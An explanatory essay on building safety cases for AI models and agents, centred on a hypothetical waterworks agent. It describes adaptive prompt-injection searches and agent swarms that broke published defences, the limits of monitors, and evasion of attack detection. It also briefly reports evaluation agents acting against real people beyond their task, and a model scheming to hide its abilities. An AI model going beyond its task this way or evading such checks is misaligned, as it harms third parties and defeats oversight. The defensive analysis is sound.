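The model was available again by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that its new filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The model returned within Clymer and colleagues' one-month period, but that period began with a government order rather than a risk estimate. Under their framework, a bypass refutes the top claim only if it pushes expected harm above T, which would have given Anthropic and the government a specific question to argue about. Anthropic was in effect arguing that this bypass added almost no expected harm. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not tell which part of that argument the government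 rejected.

A dispute like this is hard to settle without a number for T, or at least for how well the safeguards must work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's framework that refers to catching a high share of harmful requests without specifying a percentage.

Developers may also weaken safeguards on purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred work such as virology. This may have been a reasonable trade, but Clymer and colleagues' third claim is that the developer maintains or improves its safeguards. A developer using their safety case would have to repeat the red-team tests before making such a change.

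### Certification against a failure budget

A developer can also set a limit on how often the system fails in tests instead of estimating harm. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, July 2026) does this for groups of AI agents that work together. The method changes one deployment rule while keeping the agents and their task the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from that rule.

In Chen's experiment, three agents share 12 units of resources and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a common target. If they fall short, a rule decides who is removed from the game, which stands for something like a shutdown in a real system. One rule removes all three agents at the end if the group has failed. The other four remove a random agent, the agent that loses a vote, the poorest agent or the richest. Chen tested seven language models on 228 combinations of resources and targets under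 all five rules, in 33,924 games.

Changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents lost by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents lost, and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% lost. Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations.

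Small changes in wording also had large effects. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 22% of games when the text did not say who would bear the loss, and in 81% when the text named the poorest agent, although the payoffs were identical. Leaving out the name helped much less over three rounds, where the figure reached 65%, because the agents worked out the rule by watching who disappeared.

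Chen turns these tests into a certification procedure. The developer runs trials with its own model and conditions, and rejects a rule if the group collapses, or sacrifices an exposed member, more often than a stated limit. The certificate covers only that model in those conditions, so the developer has to rerun the trials after any change to the model, prompt, rule or resources. This is a much stricter requirement for updates than a general promise to keep testing.

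Chen does not give values for the budgets. The procedure compares them with the measured failure rate instead of an upper bound on the true rate, so a bad rule could pass by luck. The benchmark played four to six games for each combination of model, rule and conditions. By the zero-failure formula, six games without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 39%.

Nobody is attacking Chen's agents, so it makes sense to measure a failure rate. Chen lists adversarial framing and collusion among the "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt the certificate.

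### What red-team results can support

Which claims a red-team result can support depends on what the team recorded. A single successful attack refutes the claim that nobody can break the safeguards.

An attack success rate supports a weaker claim, and only when combined with a limit on the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 1.4% chance per attempt of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in its chemical misuse test. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The figure is reassuring if the developer bans people after five suspicious requests, but much less so if they can keep trying without limit.

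The effort red-teamers need to get past a safeguard, measured in hours or dollars, supports a claim about which attackers will give up. That estimate goes out of date when someone shares a method that works or automates the search for one.

Successful red-team attacks remain useful after the developer has fixed the problems they exposed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning them into repeatable tests and including records of the attacks and fixes in the safety argument. Passing those tests shows only that the fixes still work.

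### When the harm is an action

Clymer and colleagues' safety case assumes that harm happens slowly, because their assistant only gives information, which a person then needs weeks or months to use. An agent can do the damage itself, which changes most of the calculation.

At the waterworks, the attacker is someone who plants instructions in a contractor's report. That person has no account with the operator, so identity checks and bans don't affect them. Estimating how long they would persist also helps little, because one planted sentence may be enough and a program can produce thousands of variants. The red team should therefore count the harmful actions the agent completes in a realistic copy of the system, instead of counting useful answers. The risk model needs an estimate of how much damage the agent can do before someone stops it.

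The time allowed for a response must also be shorter than the time between the action and irreversible harm. If a worn pump will fail ten days after the agent postpones its repair, the operator has ten days to notice and reverse the decision. If the agent can shut down every pump at once, no human response is fast enough, and the safety case must rely on the separate control unit that blocks the order.

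To show that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, Clymer and colleagues argue partly that rare misbehaviour is no threat because the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own. This argument fails for an agent with access to powerful tools, because a developer cannot assume that such an agent is unable to cause large-scale harm.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the start of October, including monitoring agents while they run and tighter limits on internet access.

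## Twelve defences that failed against adaptive attackers

At the waterworks, the claim that an outsider cannot get the agent to postpone an urgent repair rests on a month of failed attacks. How strongly those failures support the claim depends on whether the hired team designed its attacks for this defence or worked through a list of old tricks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks fitted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

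### The defences and the attacks

Two of the twelve mainly target jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection. The defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
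- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. A separate model reads the text going in or out and blocks anything that looks like an attack.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably taken control.

Developers of such defences usually test them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop in which the attacker proposes some text, sees how the defended system responds, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. One version used the model's internal calculations to guide the changes, and another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In a third, a language model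 kept rewriting its best attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth, people carried out the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power. Their results therefore do not show how many hours of effort an attack requires, a figure that Clymer and colleagues' safety case needs.

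### From near zero to over 90%

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks and the data it reads contains attacks. The table shows results for seven of them on two models. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a retrained version of a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates.

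| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
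| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search for an attack took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. PIGuard resisted best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used that attack to test a useless defence on the model would have measured a perfect score. The adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

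The five defences that are not in the table did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, and the search reached 96%. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either, though Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

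Automated scoring can also overstate an attacker's success. In the StruQ tests, the attacking model learned to score highly by exploiting a quirk of the scoring, so its high scores were not evidence against the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

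This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. So the program was about as good as a strong contestant, and the people did better as a group largely because they made so many different attempts.

Most of those attempts failed. Only about 0.2% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. A developer could truthfully report either that figure or the fact that the contestants together broke every scenario in the comparison.

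### A swarm of attacking agents

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a public red-teaming contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. This figure does not measure how often people could succeed if they developed attacks specifically for these models.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each gets 20 tries per scenario, so together they have at most 320. In each of 100 scenarios, the target agent is doing one job, such as booking a tutor, and the attackers have to make it take an unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure. These actions are deliberately harmless, because a model might refuse a dangerous one, such as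 deleting a user's files, even if it can't tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust target, resisting in 87% of scenarios when the swarm had 150 queries and 66% when it had all 320. More than half of the swarm's successes against it came after the 150th query, so a larger budget might well have produced more. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of scenarios at 150 queries and 10% at 320. Three leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, resisted in at most 5% of scenarios at 150 queries and 1% at 320.

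The swarm that produced those results itself ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the swarm on three weaker Gemini models, no attack on Argon succeeded at 150 queries.

The swarm also did better when it could learn from one scenario to the next. In a test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it started with no record of past strategies. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios at 150 queries when the swarm could not save new strategies, and in 5% when it could save and reuse what worked. The 87% figure for Argon comes from a test in which the swarm could not save new strategies, a restriction that real attackers don't face.

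Google switched off the defences around its models for these tests, so the figures apply to the models, not the products. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a swarm running on a weaker model with a budget of 25 queries broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios.

### Why the budget belongs in the claim

Gemini 4 Argon resisted 100%, 87% or 66% of the time, depending on who attacked it and how many tries they had. An assessor cannot check the claim that "the model resists 87% of attacks", and an operator cannot rely on it, because it leaves out those conditions.

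The number of tries is the most obvious of those conditions. The attacker's skill also matters, as the weaker swarms showed, and so does what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON in 76% of scenarios on one model without telling the attacker how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker had that information.

An attack's success rate over many tries can't be reliably calculated from its success rate on one. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. These attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try. If every try had the same independent chance, ten tries would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Some tasks are evidently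 much harder to attack than others, so testers have to measure the success rate at the number of tries that matters.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) do state their budget in *WARD*. They trained a filter for web-browsing agents against an attacker allowed up to five tries per sample. In testing, attackers almost never beat the filter with five tries, and beat it in about 3% to 6% of samples with ten. An assessor can use those figures, though ten tries is a small budget compared with 320 or 800.

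A test should allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make, which is easy to underestimate. A contractor who files one report a week would need almost three years to make 150 attempts on the waterworks' own agent. But if the agent uses a model that anyone can rent, the contractor can practise on a copy and submit only the version that works, so limiting the number of reports would not limit the number of attempts. Practising on a different model may also work, since Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks trained against one model seem to transfer reasonably well to others.

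A usable version of the waterworks claim might be that attackers who knew the defence, used the strongest public model and had 300 practice attempts per report got the agent to postpone an urgent repair in two of 100 test reports, while the agent still scheduled ordinary repairs correctly. An operator can weigh that failure rate against the damage a missed repair would do. The claim includes ordinary repairs because an agent that refused all work would also be very hard to hijack.

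### When a search finds nothing

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) retrains a model to respond to text containing a planted instruction as it would have responded to the same text without one. On Google's Gemma model, this cut the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. The French railway company SNCF helped to fund the work, and one of the researchers belongs to the French defence ministry's AI agency.

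Dhouib and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack program, which improves its attacks by comparing better attempts with worse ones. For most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so the program had no better attempts to build on. The researchers write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they limit their claims to fixed attacks.

A search can find no weaknesses in a system that has many if the attacker is too weak or the test is too short. Three weaker swarms found no way past Gemini 4 Argon in 150 queries, but a stronger swarm with the same number of queries got past it in 13 of 100 scenarios. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the attacker's early scores were uniformly low, and a test stopped at that point would have suggested that the defence held. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attempts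 that partly worked and refined them until it could beat the defence.

The zero-failure bound does not apply here, because the attempts in a search are not a random sample of future attacks. The safety case has to show that the search was reliable, and the simplest check is to run the same search on a system with a known weakness. Dhouib and colleagues' undefended Gemma model would work, since fixed attacks succeeded against it 39.5% of the time. If the adaptive program finds no successful attacks there either, the program is at fault.

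Narisetty and colleagues made a similar check when no attacks succeeded on one set of tasks, even without a defence. They confirmed that the planted text reached the agent and that the agent could carry out three of the six forbidden actions when asked directly. The agent had ignored the planted text, so they concluded that these tasks gave no evidence about the defence.

A failed search can be more convincing if, for example, the attackers used very different methods or their success rate stopped rising long before the budget ran out. It still doesn't prove that the defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken. A better attacker might still succeed, and someone has to accept that possibility knowingly.

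### Limiting what the agent can do

The main reply to these results is to limit what the agent can do instead of relying on the model's resistance to attacks. A successful attack then achieves little. Dhouib and colleagues recommend this themselves, and describe their method as an extra layer that does not replace access controls.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked throughout was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

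On their own, the 15,000 failed attacks would show only that another search found nothing. The filter's code is better evidence, because an engineer can read and test it, and clever wording cannot change its rules. But such a filter works only when the developer can specify the forbidden output in advance, so it can recognise a password much more easily than a bad maintenance schedule.

The same idea applies to actions. A program outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every action the agent attempts and refuses any that the operator's policy forbids, regardless of what the agent has read. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with the fix for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form is run as a database command. Developers stopped that attack by separating data from commands so that nothing a visitor typed could become a command, rather than by getting better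 at spotting malicious text.

With a monitor, the safety case can rest on a different claim, that the agent cannot do certain things even if an attacker controls it completely. Three conditions, which security engineers have used since the 1970s, would support this claim: the monitor checks every action, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. A red team can test the first two without fooling the model, because the operator can give the team the agent's tools. The control unit at the waterworks is a monitor of this kind, and railway signalling likewise blocks a conflicting route no matter who requests it.

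An agent can also settle its plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. CaMeL, a system that combines this with checks on where each piece of data came from, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because most of the attacks would certainly have failed. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

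### How well the limits hold

Developers have tested most of these systems against fixed attacks, as they did with the twelve defences that failed. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security tools based on such limits, therefore tested one of them, Progent, with an adaptive attack. Progent checks each action against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. A language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task, so the attack tried to trick that model into permitting a forbidden action.

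The test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent and was run three times. Without Progent, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. With Progent, they succeeded 4.2% of the time, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language model.

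This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the attack to fool the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. They did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's internal workings, or attacks that use only actions the rules already allow. They also did not test a stronger agent or any other system of this type.

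The attacks that use only permitted actions are the most worrying for an operator. At the waterworks, the agent's job includes postponing repairs, so a monitor that only checks whether the agent is allowed to postpone them will let a malicious postponement through. The operator could forbid anyone to postpone a repair to a pump whose vibration sensor reads above a set limit, but this works only if outsiders cannot alter the sensor reading.

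Some gaps remain even if the monitor works perfectly:

- Many systems of this kind treat the user's own words as trusted, but a user may paste in text that an attacker wrote.
- Some jobs require the agent to act on what outsiders write, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an e-mail asks for one. Developers usually have the agent ask the user first, and users who get many such requests start approving them without looking.
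- A monitor of actions does nothing about a misleading summary that leads a person to make a bad decision.

In these situations, the safety case still depends on how well the model resists attack, and therefore on adversarial testing. Design limits reduce the number of claims that need evidence from testing. An operator should apply these limits first to the actions that would do the most damage.

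### How quickly the evidence ages

Adversarial test results go out of date, whether the attack succeeded or failed. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Adaptive attacks broke models that autumn, but most of those methods have since stopped working too. An attack that worked in the past therefore does not show that a new model is weak. It is more dangerous to rely on an old test in which the attack failed, because a system can become less safe even if nobody changes it.

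Suppose an operator had approved an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash after testing it with a swarm that ran on the same model. At 150 queries, the agent would have resisted in 82% of scenarios. Against a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon, it resists in 31%. The operator's software has not changed, so a rule that requires new tests only after a modification would not have led to a retest.

Developers can update part of the evidence with little effort by repeating old attacks on each new version, as OpenAI does when it tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. To find new weaknesses, they need to run a new search with the best attacker available.

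*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and that by December two models, with their safeguards disabled, had beaten AISI's hardest network in every completed run. An annual review of an agent's safety case could miss a change of that size. It would be safer to record which model the attackers used and to repeat the search for successful attacks whenever a substantially stronger model becomes available. Evidence about a reference monitor lasts longer because it depends much less on how persuasive the attacker is, but the operator has to check the monitor again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

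## How confidence is argued in a cyber-misuse safety case

Testing cannot rule out a better attacker, so someone has to decide how much confidence a safety case deserves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to do this systematically, using a published safety case template for a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

The template uses an "inability" argument, in which the model is safe to release because it is too weak to give attackers serious help, even without safeguards. This argument no longer works for the strongest models, two of which had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network by December 2026. But half of the template deals with how to argue about attacks nobody has invented yet, which is still a problem. Developers can test whether a model helps with known kinds of attack. For new kinds, the template relies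 on watching for them after release and switching the model off quickly if one appears.

### Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues examined the template using Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing and checking safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* after seeing traditional safety cases work poorly for machine learning and for systems that must be secure.

In many safety cases, the sub-claims make the claim above them likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive where possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above must be true. This usually takes an extra "side-claim" that states the condition on which the step depends, which a reviewer can then challenge. At the waterworks, the condition is that the agent can endanger the supply in only three ways.

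Assurance 2.0 also has a test for evidence. It is not enough that the evidence fits the claim, because it might fit the opposite just as well. One measure of its weight, which the codebreaker I. J. Good devised, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

weight = log [ P(e | c) / P(e | not c) ]

If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence has no weight. A defence's perfect score against Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini therefore has no weight, because that attack failed even without a defence. Surviving their adaptive search across many scenarios would have real weight, because a useless defence would be very unlikely to survive it. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise assessors to make this comparison using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers.

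The remaining part of the method is an active search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, say the search must continue until "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". They call a case that meets this standard indefeasible. It may still contain residual doubts, as long as someone has examined each one, accepted it and recorded that decision.

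### Kinds of defeater

Suppose the waterworks claims that outsiders cannot get its agent to postpone an urgent repair, and the evidence is the hired team's month of failed attacks. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, an outsider's report did postpone an urgent repair last week.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. The team might have attacked an older version of the agent.
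- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. The team might have lost half of its records.

Bloomfield and Rushby use only the first two terms and count inadequate evidence as undercutting. The distinction matters because more testing may resolve an undercutting defeater, but a rebutting one usually requires the developer to change the system or weaken the claim.

People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft, so they are badly placed to find the case's defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that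 the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a "countercase", which argues that the system is unsafe. Software may also help find defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses two case studies to examine how well language models can suggest them.

### A defeater about monitoring

To see how the method handles a doubt about attackers, Barrett and colleagues expanded the template's argument about new kinds of attack with invented details. In their version, the developer claims that it will take at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. Three sub-claims add up to the seven days:

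- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- If the revised case no longer shows that the model is safe, the developer takes it offline within one day.

A side-claim adds that there is no delay between these steps.

The defeater for the first sub-claim is that attackers have launched new kinds of attack, without AI, that went undetected for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues give the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware as examples. Until someone resolves this defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the sub-claim and every claim above it as unsupported, including the top claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

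The developer could try to refute the defeater, but this is difficult because attackers work hard to avoid detection. The developer could also reduce the model's ability to produce new kinds of attack, then collect fresh evidence. Barrett and colleagues think the defeater would probably stand. If the doubt is serious and the developer cannot reduce it, the safety case fails.

They then assume, for the sake of argument, that monitoring would eventually catch every attack and that the only doubt is whether it would do so within a day. This turns the defeater into a smaller residual doubt, which someone could accept. The assumption is generous. Elsewhere in their example, they argue that a new attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in seven days, because no past attack has done more in the seven days after its detection, but an attack that goes unnoticed for weeks can do most of its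 damage before those seven days begin.

Before anyone accepts a residual doubt, they have to assess how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers can often use past failures to do this. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system is built to survive two faults, and the doubt is what happens if a third occurs. Past failures give some idea of how often that will be, but there are no records of attacks that do not exist yet. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can assess those attacks in advance, yet accepting the doubt about monitoring requires assessing them. Barrett and colleagues found no solution to this circularity and expect it to recur in other safety cases for advanced AI. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the case depends less on foreseeing the attack.

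### Adding up the doubts

Even if every doubt is small, together they can be large. Suppose a claim holds only if ten sub-claims are all true, and the assessor is 99% confident in each. The doubt about each is 1%. In the worst case, no two of these doubts overlap, so the total doubt is 10% and the assessor can be sure of only 90% confidence in the whole. In general:

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about its sub-claims)

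The true figure depends on how the doubts are related.

| If the ten sub-claims… | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|
| are never false at the same time | 90% |
| are independent | 90.4% |
| are always true or false together | 99% |

Barrett and colleagues applied these rules to the monitoring argument, which has seven elements: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delay. With illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90% for the elements, multiplying them gives 17% confidence in the whole argument, and summing the doubts gives zero confidence. To reach 95%, the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. That seems hard to justify for the claim that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day.

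A complete safety case is much larger. With a hundred elements at 99% each, confidence in the whole falls to 37% if the elements are independent, and the guaranteed minimum without that assumption is zero. The rules also penalise careful work, because writing down a hidden assumption as a new side-claim lowers the calculated confidence even though the argument is no weaker.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules but no longer recommend them for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they say the results are always very low and barely depend on the argument. Their new method has different rules for different kinds of argument.

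If two sub-claims independently support the same conclusion, the assessor multiplies the doubts instead of adding them. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from analysis of the code itself. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The assessor then has to multiply that figure by their confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient. If that is only 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than for either method alone.

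If the sub-claims instead cover separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence levels, weighting each by its hazard's share of the risk. If the assessor is 90% confident about a hazard that carries 60% of the risk, 95% confident about one that carries 30%, and 80% confident about one that carries the remaining 10%, overall confidence is 90.5%.

These rules are more sensible for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker can undermine both. Two filters may each stop 90% of known attacks and miss different ones, yet an adaptive attacker will look for an input that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters did not solve this problem. If an assessor cannot show that the filters are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule is to use the higher of the two confidence levels, so the second filter adds no confidence. The weighted average has a similar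 weakness, because attackers who can choose between hazards will shift the risk towards the one with the weakest defence.

The older rules still suit some arguments, such as the monitoring example that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. The developer meets the seven-day deadline only if detection, revision and shutdown all happen on time. Each step therefore adds its own doubt, and the discouraging calculation still applies to this part of the template.

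### Counting resolved defeaters

In Baconian probability, named after Francis Bacon, the assessor compares the number of defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that the developer has resolved with the number identified. If the developer has found ten and resolved eight, the result is 8|10, read as "eight out of ten". This is not a percentage and does not mean there is an 80% chance that the claim is true. Confidence is meant to grow as people think of reasons to doubt a claim and then remove them, but the method does not define by how much.

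Counting resolved defeaters treats them all as equal. A case with a score of 9|10 may be worthless if the unresolved defeater is that attackers can switch off the monitor. The score also depends on how hard people looked, since a team that barely searches, finds three easy defeaters and resolves them gets a perfect 3|3.

The number of defeaters is also easy to inflate. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024) note that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater. "The team tested the current version" becomes "the team may have tested the wrong version", which the author resolves at once. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording how severe each defeater is and why it was included or dismissed. Reviewers can then see whether a long list contains serious doubts, which they can't tell from the count alone.

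Views also differ on whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence at all. On one view, it only restores the confidence the assessor had before anyone raised the doubt. On the other, confidence should rise somewhat because the case has survived a challenge. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. An increase seems reasonable when a capable critic searched hard for the doubt, but not when the case's author invented it to dismiss it.

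### Where the numbers come from

All the percentage methods need someone to supply the initial estimates. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they used 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the group's answers and revised its own, for up to five rounds. This imitates the Delphi method, a standard way to combine expert forecasts. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened.

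The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the original template was valid. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that the model would scheme to hide its abilities, was 19%. Repeating the process ten times changed the results little, which Barrett and colleagues consider a strength. But copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement shows only that the procedure is repeatable, not that the estimates are right. Success on general forecasting questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging a cyber safety case.

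Barrett and colleagues concluded that the final percentage is too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model, but found the numbers more useful for comparisons. In their example, refuting the defeater about slow detection would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the defeater that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. A team with limited time could use this to decide what to investigate first, even if all three figures are wrong. They also suggest making a probability part of the claim, for instance that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated limit. Clymer and colleagues do something similar with expected harm in their misuse case, and conservative Bayesian inference does it with failure rates.

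According to Rushby, Arcadia Impact, the organisation behind Barrett and colleagues' work, has since used Assurance 2.0 to structure an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases in industries such as cars, defence, aviation and rail. Only two had used a numerical method to calculate confidence on a real system. All 19 relied on review by other people, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and one had a positive opinion.

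Their objections were mostly practical. They did not trust people to turn a complicated judgement into a number, and they expected trouble explaining to a regulator why the answer was 86%. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who do not know where it came from may trust it. This fits earlier research, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, which found that all 12 of the methods it examined for calculating confidence could produce implausible results.

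Participants had a better opinion of defeaters. One participant's company had written a safety case for each release of its product, and when it first searched them for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix. But participants also said that they did not know when to stop looking. Unlike other safety analyses, a search for defeaters has no criteria for when it is complete.

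The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so they may not be typical. More importantly for AI agents, only four had prepared a case mainly about security. Their experience shows that defeaters help find mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works against attackers.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the calculation of confidence as still a research topic in their safety case templates for Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory. They expect that in many cases people will simply work on the defeaters until they judge that none is significant. This is close to what the interviewees do, and it leaves the decision to those people's judgement.

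### When attackers invent new defeaters

A list of defeaters for a pump can become nearly complete, but a list for a model is harder to complete because attackers look for new ways to break it. If a developer blocks one technique, they turn to others, so resolving one defeater can lead directly to the discovery of another. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while the defender has to protect against all of them. They also say that a case stops being indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Read strictly, this rules out any case that depends on a model's resistance to attack. Developers could have resolved every defeater they had listed for the twelve broken defences and still missed the attacks that broke them.

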